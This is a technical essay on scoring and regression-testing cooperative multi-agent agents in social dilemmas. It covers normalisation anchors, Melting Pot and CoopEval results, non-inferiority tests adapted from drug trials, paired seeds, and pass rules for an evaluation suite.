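When the agent and the baseline have played the same scenario, the evaluator has a result R for the agent and R_b for the baseline, which can be welfare or the agents' own returns. If the agent only has to do better than the baseline in one scenario, comparing R with R_b is enough. To measure how much better it did, or to average over several scenarios, the evaluator has to combine R and R_b into a score, and which agent passes can depend on the formula.

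### Differences and percentages

The simplest score is the difference, R − R_b. It stays the same if everyone's payoff rises by a constant, and its unit is easy to understand. But differences can't be compared directly across settings, because one extra token of welfare per player is a sixth of the gains from cooperation in setting A, a twentieth in B and half in C.

Averaging differences across environments gives most of the weight to the environment with the largest payoffs. In Coopetition-Gym's five collective-action environments, the learning method ISAC beat the best constant action by 54,910 points in ApacheProject and by 1,158 in TeamProduction. ApacheProject accounts for 89% of ISAC's total lead, although ISAC's lead was proportionally larger in TeamProduction.

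Pant and Yu report these results as percentage gaps:

gap = 100 × (R − R_b) / |R_b|

Dividing by the absolute value of R_b keeps the gap positive for a better agent even when the baseline's return is negative. Changing the unit of payoff doesn't affect the gap, but adding a constant to every payoff does. The table compares four full contributors with four free riders in setting A, using four ways of recording the same payoffs.

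| What the record counts | Full contributors | Free riders | Percentage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the end of the round | 16 | 10 | 60% |
| The same, plus a bonus of 10 | 26 | 20 | 30% |
| The same, minus a fee of 9 | 7 | 1 | 600% |
| Profit over the 10 tokens each player started with | 6 | 0 | Undefined |

Recording profit is a perfectly reasonable choice, and it makes the score impossible to calculate.

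A baseline close to zero also makes the percentage gap misleading. In one of Melting Pot's rock-paper-scissors scenarios, Leibo and colleagues list a return of 0.01 for random play and 0.03 for V-MPO, a learning method. V-MPO's gap is therefore 200%, although its return is far below the 0.56 earned by an exploiter trained on that scenario. The published returns are also rounded to two decimals, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 67% to 600%.

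Averaging percentages can also make each of two agents look better than the other, depending on which one is the baseline. Suppose agent X earns 10 in one scenario and 2 in another, while agent Y earns 6 and 4. With Y as the baseline, X earns 1.67 times as much in the first scenario and 0.5 times as much in the second, so X is 8% better on average. With X as the baseline, Y's ratios are 0.6 and 2, so Y is 30% better on average.

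Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call this a critical flaw, because the choice of algorithm in the denominator can change the ranking. A geometric mean removes the contradiction, because Y's average ratio to X becomes 1.10 and X's ratio to Y becomes 0.91. But it doesn't help with added constants, and it can't be used when returns are negative.

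### The min-max score

The min-max score uses two reference results, a lower anchor L and an upper anchor U:

score = (R − L) / (U − L)

A result equal to L scores 0 and one equal to U scores 1. If every payoff becomes aR + b, with a above 0, the score stays the same:

((aR + b) − (aL + b)) / ((aU + b) − (aL + b)) = a(R − L) / (a(U − L)) = (R − L) / (U − L)

Full contributors therefore score 1 and free riders score 0 in all four rows of the table above. When L = W_N and U = W*, the required share of the gains from cooperation, f, is a pass mark on this scale.

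The formula also works when lower numbers are better. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) scores AI agents in machine-learning competitions, some of which measure accuracy and others error. A submission that does nothing scores 0, and one at the gold-medal threshold scores 100. When the metric is error, the numerator and denominator both change sign, so the score still rises as the agent improves.

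The proof assumes that the evaluator measures the anchors in the same way as the agent's result. Anchors from stored data can break this assumption. For a task in which two agents control a simulated ant, *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses anchors of 895.37 and 2,124.15, both from recorded episodes. If a new version of the simulator added 100 points to every episode, each score would rise by 0.08 even though no agent had improved.

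The upper anchor must also be higher than the lower one, which may not hold when both are policies. Suppose an evaluator using setting A places an agent with three free riders and scores the agent's own payoff, with random play as the lower anchor and full contribution as the upper one. Random play earns 7 tokens and full contribution only 4. An agent that gives 8 tokens earns 5.2 and scores 0.6, while a full contributor earns less but scores 1.

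*Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) inverts the fraction in a similar case, where the agent and the baseline both do worse than random play. The agent above would then score 1.67, correctly ahead of the full contributor. But a free rider, which earns 10 and beats them both, would score −1, because the inversion doesn't apply to an agent that does better than random play. Choosing another upper anchor is safer.

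A min-max score also gives equal credit for equal gains in return, although Jordan and colleagues point out that the last steps of a task may be much harder than the first. They propose performance percentiles instead, which replace each result with the share of reference runs that did no better. The reference runs are a weighted mix from all the algorithms under comparison. Percentiles stay the same under any change of scale that preserves the order of results. However, they depend on which algorithms are in the mix, which is a drawback for a cooperation test. If all the algorithms are free riders, an agent that contributes one token could reach the top percentile.

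### Best-response proximity

The best achievable result depends on the co-players, so the upper anchor should too. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of tests that calculates an upper anchor for each partner. It covers zero-shot coordination, in which an agent works with partners it never encountered in training, in games where all players share the same reward.

They first train a varied set of partners by giving each one the game's normal reward plus bonuses or penalties for particular events. With each partner they train a best response, an agent that tries to earn as much of the normal reward as possible alongside that partner. They then select partners whose best responses behave differently from one another, and add earlier, less skilled versions of the same partners. The score, best-response proximity, is

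proximity = average over partners of (agent's return with the partner / best response's return with the same partner)

Suppose a best response earns 200 points with a skilled partner and 40 with a clumsy one, while the agent under test earns 100 and 36. The agent's raw return is higher with the skilled partner, but its proximity to the best response is lower, at 0.5 compared with 0.9 for the clumsy partner. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the cooking game Overcooked, where agents trained with existing methods came closer to the best response with moderate partners than with expert ones.

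They also tested seven methods in a football game with three attackers. Agents trained only with copies of themselves reached a proximity of 0.20, and the other six methods reached between 0.66 and 0.81. In two Overcooked kitchens, the ranking of five methods with artificial partners closely matched their ranking with human partners, with correlations of 0.90 and 1.00. The sample is small, but the match is some evidence that the artificial partners resemble people in the respects that matter.

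The measure has no lower anchor. This matters little in a cooking game, where a team that does nothing earns nothing, but it makes the score misleading in the public goods game. The next table shows the score for the welfare that a free rider achieves in setting A over ten rounds. In each row, the highest welfare is what a full contributor would achieve in the same seat.

| Three co-players | Welfare with a free rider | Highest possible welfare | Proximity | Min-max score with the free rider as L |
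|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional contributors | 14.5 | 16 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Free riders | 10 | 11.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Matchers | 11.3 | 16 | 0.71 | 0 |

An agent that never contributes would average 0.83. Because the measure is a ratio, adding a constant to the payoffs also changes it.

The averaging method matters too. Wang and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results to make the average more reliable. If an agent has a proximity of 0.9 with fifteen partners and 0 with five others, its interquartile mean is 0.9, while its ordinary mean is 0.675. An evaluator deciding whether to release the agent needs to know about those five partners. The researchers also recommend reporting the range of the middle half of the scores, but that leaves out the same five partners.

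As with estimates of W*, poor training of the best response makes the denominator too small and the agent's score too high.

### How Melting Pot's anchors failed

Melting Pot 2.0 uses min-max scores, and Agapiou and colleagues openly discuss the flaws in these scores. Random play was meant to give a rough lower bound and the exploiter a rough upper one. The exploiter had a large advantage because it trained for a billion steps with the co-players that the other agents would meet only in the test. The final scale gives 0 to the agent that did worst in a scenario and 1 to the agent that did best, usually random play and the exploiter respectively.

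The first exploiter did no better than random play in 16 scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues replaced it in the five rock-paper-scissors scenarios but not in the other eleven, which include four in the cooking games and three in a paintball game. They warn that scores look artificially high when the exploiter fails. Suppose random play earns 20 points, the exploiter 19, and three trained agents 18, 21 and 22. The agent with 22 points scores 1 for beating random play by 2 points, and a reader can't tell from that score that a competent agent might have earned 60.

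The opposite problem arises in the cooking scenario where random play came first because it kept out of its skilled co-players' way. There, an agent that contributes nothing useful gets the score of 1. An agent that tries to help but sometimes gets in the way scores lower, so a high pass mark would reward developers for making their agents idle.

Coins failed for another reason. In this game, two players collect coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Agents that defect usually end up with about zero, and agents that cooperate earn large positive returns. Random play earned a large negative return, so every trained agent appeared to do well by comparison. But the researchers watched the agents play and found that none had learnt to cooperate.

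Some invented numbers show how this happens. If random play earns −100, mutual defection 0 and mutual cooperation 50, a defector scores

(0 − (−100)) / (50 − (−100)) = 0.67

Everything from complete defection to complete cooperation falls in the top third of the scale, so an agent that always defects would pass a bar of 0.6. With mutual defection as the lower anchor, that agent scores 0, and an agent that earns 25 scores 0.5 instead of 0.83.

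The same choice matters in setting A, even though random play does better than defection there. Take an agent that always gives 6 tokens to three matchers. Its welfare score is 0.6 if the zero point is a free rider's result, but 0.2 if the zero point is the result of a random player, who already gives 5 tokens on average. Both scores are valid, but the first measures how much the agent cooperates and the second measures how much more it cooperates than a random player does.

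### The contest leaderboard

The organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot contest adopted this scale. According to AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the contest, the worst published baseline in each scenario would score 0 and the best would score 1, and scores could fall outside that range. The organisers would average the scenario scores within each substrate, then average the results across the four substrates.

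The leaderboard did not follow this rule at first. According to AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, it had used the exploiter as the upper anchor and random play as the lower one, even in scenarios where another baseline had scored higher or lower. The organisers recalculated the scores with the correct anchors. They expected the scores to change but not the ranking, reasoning that the correction would rescale every team's score in a scenario equally.

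They may have been right, because the two sets of anchors were the same in most scenarios. But the argument holds only within one scenario. If the correction changes the anchors in only some scenarios, it also changes how much each scenario counts in the average, which can reverse a ranking. This can happen with agents X and Y from the earlier example. The lower anchor is 0 in both scenarios, and the upper anchor in the first is 10.

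| | Return in scenario 1 | Return in scenario 2 | Mean score if U = 4 in scenario 2 | Mean score if U = 8 in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 10 | 2 | (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 | (1.0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 |
| Agent Y | 6 | 4 | (0.6 + 1.0)/2 = 0.80 | (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55 |

Raising the upper anchor in the second scenario from 4 to 8 moves the overall lead from Y to X, although neither agent's play has changed. X's lead in the first scenario is always worth 0.4. Y's 2-point lead in the second is worth 0.5 when the upper anchor is 4 but only 0.25 when it is 8. The ranking switches when the anchor passes 5, because at that point Y's lead is also worth 0.4.

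The anchors affect a ranking only through the distance between them, because moving both up by the same amount lowers every agent's score in that scenario equally. A pass result is more sensitive, since the same move can push an agent below the pass mark.

### Anchors from the payoff table

In a simple game, the evaluator can read the anchors from the rules instead of training exploiters. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, sets 0 at the payoff when everyone defects and 1 at the payoff when everyone cooperates. This put four social dilemmas with different payoffs on one scale, so the researchers could compare mechanisms, which are additions to a game that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. Six language models played one another in every combination, each instructed to maximise its own points.

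| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing: the players meet once | 0.072 |
| Fuller reputation | New partners each round, with their histories and those of their former partners | 0.227 |
| Basic reputation | New partners each round, with only their own histories | 0.321 |
| Repetition | More rounds with the same partners | 0.587 |
| Mediation | A third party to which players can delegate their moves | 0.695 |
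| Contracts | Agreed payments between players that depend on their moves | 0.801 |

The models achieved about 7% of the gains from cooperation without a mechanism and about 80% with contracts. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cautions that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism. The reputation systems, for example, gave the models no way to agree on how to interpret one another's histories, and a different design might do better.

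The averages measure welfare, but a single model's score measures its own payoff and can fall below 0 or above 1. In CoopEval's three-player public goods game, each player gets 1 point if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate. A free rider with two cooperators gets 2 points and scores 2, while a lone cooperator gets 0.5 and scores −1. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138. Full cooperation by everyone scores only 1, so the model must have gained at some other model's expense. A pass rule that treated 1.138 as better cooperation than 1.0 would reward that gain.

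Even with fixed anchors, a model's score depends on its co-players. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the more successful models. Against the resulting population, with the same anchors, the same Gemini model's score under contracts fell to 0.999, and GPT-4o's score without a mechanism fell from −0.132 to −0.335.

### Frozen and updated anchors

A min-max score can serve either kind of criterion. Requiring a score of at least f is the same as requiring

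R ≥ L + f(U − L)

If the evaluator fixes L and U in advance, the right-hand side is constant and the criterion is absolute. In setting A, where the anchors are 10 and 16 tokens, a pass mark of 0.6 always means 13.6 tokens, however well other agents do.

If the anchors are updated with the latest results, the criterion is relative. Suppose the lower anchor is the 13 tokens that four random players earn and the upper anchor is the best result so far, 14.5 tokens. A group that earns 14.1 tokens scores 0.73 and passes a threshold of 0.6. When somebody submits a group that earns 16, the first group's score drops to 0.37 and it fails, although its welfare has not changed.

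Some evaluators go further and take both anchors from the agents under comparison. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a set of Atari games for testing AI, describes this method and its main weakness. In the game Venture, the best algorithm scored 1.0 although none came close to a human player. With only two algorithms, one always scores 1 and the other 0, however small the difference between them.

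The Melting Pot contest combined the two approaches. It ranked the teams against one another, but it used baselines published the year before to set the score of 1.0, so that standard didn't change as teams improved.

Frozen anchors are better for a release decision, since an agent shouldn't become fit for release just because its competitors got worse. Updated anchors suit a benchmark that tracks the best current method. In either case, the evaluator should give the anchors a version number and publish it with every score, because two scores of 0.7 from different versions are not comparable.

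### Checking the anchors

Most of the failures above would have been visible in the anchor values before anyone tested an agent. The evaluator can look for them as follows:

1. Score a constant defector and a known cooperator in every scenario. If the defector scores well above 0, as in Coins, use its result as the lower anchor. If it scores higher than the cooperator, go back to the choice of quantity.
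2. Confirm that U is above L by much more than chance could explain. If they are 0.5 tokens apart and the agent's average has a standard error of 0.2, the score has a standard error of 0.4 before counting any uncertainty in the anchors. Run more episodes, find a better upper anchor or drop the scenario.
3. Use averages over many episodes as anchors. The study with the simulated ant took its upper anchor from the single best expert run and its lower one from the worst run in a weaker set of data. On such a scale, even the expert averages less than 1 unless all its runs are equally good.
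4. Keep scores that fall outside 0 and 1. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* leaves scores above 100 as they are. In a cooperation test, a welfare score above 1 means that U was not the best possible result, while an individual score above 1 may be a sign of exploitation. Cutting both off at 1 would hide the difference.
5. Recalculate the verdict with a second plausible set of anchors, such as defection in place of random play. If an agent passes with one set and fails with the other, report both results.
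6. Publish the raw returns and the anchor values for each scenario, so that others can recalculate the scores if an anchor turns out to be wrong.

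## Testing whether a new version has got worse

Suppose that in setting B an update lowers a group's contributions from 95% of its tokens to 60%, so welfare falls from 29 tokens per player to 22. Both versions exceed a threshold of 14 and beat random play, which earns 20. The new version also meets the stricter threshold of 22, which requires 60% of the gains from cooperation. It therefore passes all three criteria, although the group has lost 7 of the 19 tokens per player that it used to gain by cooperating.

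Comparing a new version with the old one shows any fall in performance, but the evaluator still has to decide how large a fall to tolerate and how to tell a real fall from chance. Drug regulators face the same problem. When an effective treatment for a deadly disease already exists, a company usually can't ethically give some patients a placebo, so it tries to show that its new drug is not much worse than the existing one. This is called a non-inferiority trial, and the loss of effectiveness it has to rule out is the non-inferiority margin.

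### The non-inferiority test

For a new version of an agent, the test works as follows:

1. Freeze the old version, the co-players and the environment.
2. Choose the margin and the number of episodes before seeing any results.
3. Run both versions in the same seats, with the same list of random seeds.
4. For each seed, subtract the old version's welfare from the new version's. Average these differences and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average change.
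5. Pass the new version only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets the same condition for drugs. Under this condition, a version whose true performance has fallen by the full margin has a 2.5% chance of passing.

The evaluator should rerun the old version instead of relying on its recorded score. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) compared published win rates for QMIX, a popular training method, on one StarCraft map. Papers that used the same version of the game and the same amount of training still reported different results. A new agent could therefore appear worse or better than the old one because of an unreported detail of the old test.

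### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Evaluators often take the shortcut of passing a new version if a test finds no significant difference between it and the old one. A developer could then get almost any update through by running fewer episodes, because small tests often miss real declines. For example, if welfare varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 4 tokens and the evaluator runs only ten episodes per version, the test will miss a true fall of 3 tokens more often than it detects it.

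A drug trial described in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) shows the danger of treating a non-significant difference as evidence that a new drug is no worse. The trial compared ximelagatran, a new blood thinner, with the standard drug warfarin. Strokes and related blockages were 1.39 times as frequent with ximelagatran, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The difference was not significant, because the interval includes 1. But the trial failed to show non-inferiority, because the interval also includes a doubling of the risk and the margin allowed an increase of only 38%.

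The FDA also describes two results that may seem odd. A drug can fail even when the trial found no difference, if the interval is too wide to rule out a serious loss. It can also pass when the trial showed it to be slightly worse, as long as the whole interval lies within the margin. Both results are correct because the test is meant only to determine whether the loss is tolerable.

A failed test doesn't by itself prove a regression. If the interval runs from −1.5 to 0.7 and the margin is 1, the result is inconclusive. For the update that lost 7 tokens, 100 episodes per version would give an interval from about −8.1 to −5.9, which proves a fall far larger than the margin. A report should distinguish inconclusive results from proven regressions so that readers know whether to run more episodes or repair the new version.

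The evaluator shouldn't keep adding episodes until the version passes, because each extra look at the results gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. It is safer to fix the size of a second test in advance, run it on new seeds, and base the new verdict only on its results.

### Choosing the margin

The FDA distinguishes the whole benefit of the existing drug over a placebo, which is the largest margin that could make sense, from the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept, which is usually smaller. For example, earlier trials had shown that streptokinase, a treatment for heart attacks, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1. Regulators decided that a new drug, reteplase, had to keep at least half of this benefit. Its trial met that requirement by ruling out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 percentage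 points, which is half of 2.1.

In the public goods game, constant defection corresponds to the placebo. The old version in setting B earns 19 tokens more than free riders, so requiring a new version to keep half of that benefit would allow a margin of 9.5 tokens, and the update that lost 7 tokens would pass. Trials of heart drugs often use the 50% rule partly because a stricter margin would require impractically many patients. Running more episodes is usually much easier than recruiting more patients, so software evaluators can use a stricter margin.

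The European Medicines Agency adds that setting the margin as a fraction of the benefit does not in itself justify it. If a drug works very well, losing a large part of its effect may still be unacceptable. An evaluator should likewise work out what the margin means in practice. In setting B, a margin of 1 token lets each player contribute up to half a token less per round, out of 10, which is 5% of the gains from cooperation. The same share would give a margin of 0.3 tokens in setting A and 0.1 in setting C.

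These smaller margins don't necessarily require more episodes. If contributions vary by the same amount in all three settings, the spread of welfare shrinks along with the margin.

The margin also depends on how many seats the new version fills. Suppose one focal agent in setting B plays with three co-players who don't react to it. If it cuts its contributions from 95% to 60%, welfare per player falls by only 1.75 tokens instead of 7. A margin of 1 token would let this agent cut its contributions by 20 percentage points, so the evaluator should reduce the margin to 0.25 tokens to keep the test as strict as before.

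The guard on co-players' returns needs a margin of its own.

### Paired seeds and the number of episodes

Suppose the evaluator runs each version for 100 episodes. The old version averages 25 tokens per player and the new one averages 24.6, an observed fall of 0.4. Welfare has a standard deviation of 4 tokens between episodes, partly because some episodes have more generous co-players than others. The margin is 1 token.

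If each version plays its own random episodes, the standard error of the change is √(4²/100 + 4²/100) = 0.57. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of −0.4, so its lower end is −1.51 and the new version fails.

If both versions play with the same seeds, an episode with generous co-players raises both scores and largely cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. With a standard deviation σ for each version and a correlation ρ between their scores, the standard deviation of the difference is

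√(2σ²(1 − ρ))

With a correlation of 0.8, this is 2.53 tokens. The standard error is then 0.25 and the interval extends down only to −0.90, so the version passes.

The evaluator can calculate how many episodes the test needs before running it:

n = 2σ²(1 − ρ)(1.96 + 0.84)² / margin²

Here 1.96 sets the chance of passing a version that has got worse by the full margin at 2.5%, and 0.84 gives an unchanged version an 80% chance of passing.

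| | Separate episodes | Paired seeds, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the change | −1.51 to 0.71 | −0.90 to 0.10 |
| Verdict with a margin of 1 | Fail | Pass |
| Chance that an unchanged version passes with 100 episodes | 42% | 98% |
| Episodes per version for an 80% chance | About 251 | About 51 |

Without pairing, the 100-episode test fails an unchanged version more than half the time, so developers would probably soon learn to ignore it. Halving the margin to 0.5 tokens quadruples the number of episodes needed, to about 1,005 without pairing and 201 with it. At the original 1-token margin, a version that has lost 0.4 tokens also needs more episodes than an unchanged one, because it is closer to the margin. It needs about 698 without pairing and 140 with it for an 80% chance of passing.

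Pairing seeds helps only if the analysis compares results seed by seed. Coopetition-Gym's protocol runs every method on the same 100 evaluation seeds, but its sample code compares methods with Welch's t-test, which treats the two sets of results as independent. In the example above, the new version would fail if the interval were calculated that way, even though the evaluator had paired the seeds.

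Running both versions on the same seeds doesn't guarantee identical conditions. If the agents and the environment draw from the same stream of random numbers, one extra draw by an agent changes every later random draw in the episode. Giving the environment, the co-players and the focal agents separate streams prevents this. Developers may also tune their agents to a fixed list of seeds, so the evaluator should replace the list from time to time and run both versions on the new one.

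### Checking that the test can detect a fall

Faults in a drug trial often make the two treatments look alike. This can let an inferior drug pass a non-inferiority test, whereas a test of whether a new drug is better than an old one will usually fail to find an improvement. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%.

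The same can happen in software. If a loading error makes the old version play in place of the new one in 10% of episodes, a true fall of 1.1 tokens is measured as 0.99, just inside the margin.

The European Medicines Agency considers it scientifically ideal to compare three groups of patients, one on the new drug, one on the old drug and one on a placebo. If the old drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial could not have detected a loss of effectiveness. This design is often unethical in medicine, but an evaluator can run an agent that always defects in the same seats as the old and new versions. If the old version beats that agent by little more than the margin, the scenario can't show whether the new version has got worse.

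The evaluator can also run the test on a deliberately damaged copy of the old version. In setting B, a copy whose players each contribute 1 token less per round loses 2 tokens of welfare, twice the margin. If this copy passes, the test is broken or too lenient.

### Repeated episodes and repeated training runs

The calculation above compares two particular agents, which is enough for deciding whether to release one of them. But to find out whether a change to the training code makes agents less cooperative in general, a developer has to train several agents with each version of the code, because the same code can produce quite different agents from different random seeds.

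More episodes can't replace these training runs. Suppose that agents trained from the same code differ in average welfare with a standard deviation of 2 tokens, and that each agent's welfare varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 4 tokens.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.64 |

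Running 100 times as many episodes barely improves the estimate, because they all come from the same agent. Spreading the original 100 episodes over ten training runs cuts the error by nearly two thirds. But an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 1 token would still require about 65 training runs per version. Developers who can't do that many should choose a wider margin and report it, or limit their claim to the agents they tested.

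Pant and Yu found that results from a few training runs can be very misleading in PlatformEcosystem, one of the Coopetition-Gym environments. They first trained each method with seven seeds and later added three more, after which the returns of four methods fell by 59% to 93%. If returns were positive, these figures can't be based on plain averages over all ten runs, because the original seven would have kept the average from falling by more than 30%. A median can fall much further if most of the original runs had good results but the new runs put bad results in the majority.

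The returns seemed to form two clusters, one at roughly 2,500 to 3,400 and the other at roughly 42,000 to 117,000, with none in between. Pant and Yu checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from a single-peaked distribution. They confirmed more than one peak for MATD3 and MADDPG, but not for M3DDPG, although its results looked similar. They got 16 results per method by combining runs that used different reward settings, so some of the clustering may come from the settings rather than chance.

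When training runs fall into two clusters, a single run is nearly useless for detecting regressions. If half of all runs end in each cluster, two runs of identical code have a 25% chance of looking like a severe regression and the same chance of looking like a great improvement. The average is also a poor description, because it may lie between the clusters, where no run ends. The evaluator should report the share of runs in each cluster and test whether the better cluster's share has fallen.

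A regression test also needs a rule for runs that crash. Pant and Yu mark combinations of method and environment that produce invalid numbers and leave them out of the rankings, so that nobody averages them in unnoticed. A regression test should instead count crashes as failures. If the new code crashes in two runs out of ten and the old code in none, leaving out the crashed runs would hide part of the regression.

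### Averages and reporting standards

Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no measure of uncertainty. Most used few training runs. Their proposed standard requires ten independent training runs for each method, with 32 test episodes at regular intervals during training. The final result comes from 320 episodes with the best policy found in each run.

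To combine results across tasks, "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean with a bootstrap confidence interval. A program draws runs at random from each task, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. It does this many times, and the spread of the results gives the interval.

This standard is a good starting point, but the interquartile mean can hide a regression because it leaves out the worst quarter of the results. If the new code collapses in two training runs out of ten, the interquartile mean excludes both. The evaluator should therefore judge the new version by its ordinary mean and set a separate limit on the number of collapses.

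The bootstrap can't reveal a kind of failure that didn't occur in any of the runs. If each training run has a 20% chance of collapsing, there is a 21% chance that none of seven runs collapses, and an 11% chance that none of ten does.

The standard also covers only games in which all agents share the same reward. In a social dilemma, the evaluator has to apply it separately to welfare and to each guard.

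### Agents built on language models

A language model usually picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same model can make different moves in the same situation even when the environment's seed is fixed. Setting the model to always choose the most likely word reduces this variation, but may not remove it on a shared commercial service. This setting also tests the agent in a mode that its users may never see.

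This extra randomness makes pairing less effective. If it lowers the correlation between versions from 0.8 to 0.3, the test in the worked example needs about 176 episodes per version instead of 51. The evaluator can run the extra episodes by repeating seeds or adding new ones. New seeds are usually better for the same number of episodes because they also cover more situations.

With a survival rate near 50%, ruling out a fall of 10 percentage points would take about 392 unpaired runs per version. Many tests of language models use far fewer. In the fishing experiments of 2024, the resource survived in 8 of GPT-4o's 15 runs, which is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%. A continuous measure such as welfare often needs fewer runs, because it records how badly each run went as well as whether it failed.

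Freezing a model is also harder when it runs on another company's servers, because the provider may change or withdraw it. If that model plays the co-players, the whole test changes. Alternating runs of the old and new versions on the same days at least exposes both to the same changes. A model whose weights the evaluator can store is safer for a reference that has to last for years.

### Slow drift

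Every release can pass a test against the previous version while cooperation steadily declines. Suppose the first version in setting B earns 29 tokens per player and each new release earns 0.8 less than the one before. The evaluator measures each fall to within 0.15 tokens, so the interval for the change runs from −0.95 to −0.65, and every release passes a test with a margin of 1 token. After ten releases, welfare has fallen to 21 tokens per player and contributions have fallen from 95% to 55%, and after twelve the agents do worse than random play.

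More precise measurement doesn't prevent this. With 100 paired episodes and the spread in the worked example, a release that had lost 0.8 tokens would pass about one time in eight. It would pass more often in a larger test because its true loss is smaller than the margin. Redefining the margin as 5% of the previous version's gains over free riding helps little, because ten releases that each lose the full 5% still bring welfare down to 21.4 tokens.

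In medicine, this problem is called biocreep. FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010) describes the US Government Accountability Office's concern that if each generation of drugs only has to match the one before, regulators could eventually approve drugs no better than a placebo. The office did not find that this had happened. According to Psychiatric News' *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design*, it concluded that the FDA had kept the risk small. Developers of agents may face a greater risk, since they can release several versions in the time it takes to test one drug.

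One remedy is to pin an old version, keeping it unchanged and running it alongside every new release. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* similarly recommends a single high-quality comparator for all antibiotic trials in a network. In the example, the evaluator could allow a fall of up to 1 token from the previous release and up to 2 tokens from the pinned version. The second release, 1.6 tokens below the pinned version, would still pass, but the third, 2.4 tokens below, would fail.

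The evaluator should pin a better release once a test on new seeds has confirmed the improvement. Otherwise, if the pinned version earns 22 tokens and a later release reaches 29, the release after that could fall back to 21.5 and still be within 1 token of the pinned version. The test against the previous release would catch a sudden fall of this size, but not a gradual one. The evaluator should also keep the old pinned version to check that the environment hasn't changed.

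A comparison with an old version is of little use if that version cooperated badly. If the pinned agents contribute 5% of their tokens and earn 11 each, a new version whose agents also earn 11 each passes the regression test. The FDA similarly warns that two drugs that perform alike may both be ineffective.

The remedy is an absolute floor that every release must meet, regardless of how earlier versions scored. In setting B, a floor at 80% of the gains from cooperation is 26 tokens. It rejects the pinned free riders at once and catches the slow decline at the fourth release, which earns 25.8 tokens. The comparison with earlier versions is still needed, because an agent that drops from 29 tokens to 26.5 in one update passes the floor.

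## Writing the pass rule for a whole suite

A floor and a comparison with earlier versions catch different failures, so the evaluator needs both in one rule. Machine-learning software already supports this. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has a testing tool that lets developers set a value threshold (a fixed minimum score) and a change threshold (a limit on how the new model may differ from a baseline). A model has to meet both, and developers can also apply them to separate slices of the data. MLflow, a tool for tracking and testing models, also lets developers combine a fixed minimum with a required improvement over a baseline.

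One of TensorFlow's examples allows a model's score to fall only 0.0000000001 below the baseline's. This works when both models process the same stored data, because an unchanged model gets the same score. In a cooperation test, where scores vary by chance, an unchanged version would fail about half the time. The pass rule for a cooperation suite therefore has to use margins and confidence intervals.

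### The rule in order

For each environment, the evaluator works through five steps:

1. Check the anchors before running the new agent. Constant defection should fail the floor, a known competent policy should clear it, and W* should exceed W_N by much more than chance could explain. Repair or drop any environment that fails this check.
2. Apply the absolute floor. Welfare per player must reach the required share f of the gains from cooperation that are possible with the co-players in that scenario.
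3. Compare the agent with named baselines. It must beat weak ones, such as random play, by a stated margin, and come within a stated margin of the strong ones.
4. Test for regression against the previous release and the pinned version.
5. Apply the guard that compares the co-players' returns with what they would earn alongside matchers.

The agent passes only if it passes every step in every environment, so passing one by a wide margin can't make up for failing another. In steps 2 to 5, the whole 95% interval has to lie on the passing side of the limit.

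Steps 3 and 4 support each other. The regression test works only if scores in the environment separate good agents from bad ones, and an agent that beats a weak baseline shows that they do.

The first release has no predecessor, so its result depends entirely on the other steps. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* gives a sample set-up that ignores the change threshold on the first run. On later runs, the set-up uses the latest approved model as the baseline, so small declines can add up over successive releases unless the developer also compares against a pinned version.

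### Fixing the rule before seeing results

The evaluator should write down every choice before the new agent runs, starting with the list of environments. Gorsane and colleagues showed how much this list matters by reanalysing published results for four training methods on 14 StarCraft maps. QMIX did better than VDN across all 14. On six of the maps, a typical number for papers in the field, the two performed equally well and VDN needed less experience to learn. They recommend that the designers of an environment specify a compulsory minimum set of tasks, so that researchers can't choose the favourable ones afterwards.

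The reward settings can matter just as much. Pant and Yu compared methods that train each agent independently with methods that use shared information during training. Adding a share of partners' payoffs to the rewards changed which type performed better in 11 of the 20 environments.

The plan also needs a rule for missing results. Crashes count as failures, as in the regression test. Pant and Yu used a separate symbol for runs they could not finish in time. In a pass rule, such a run should leave the verdict undecided.

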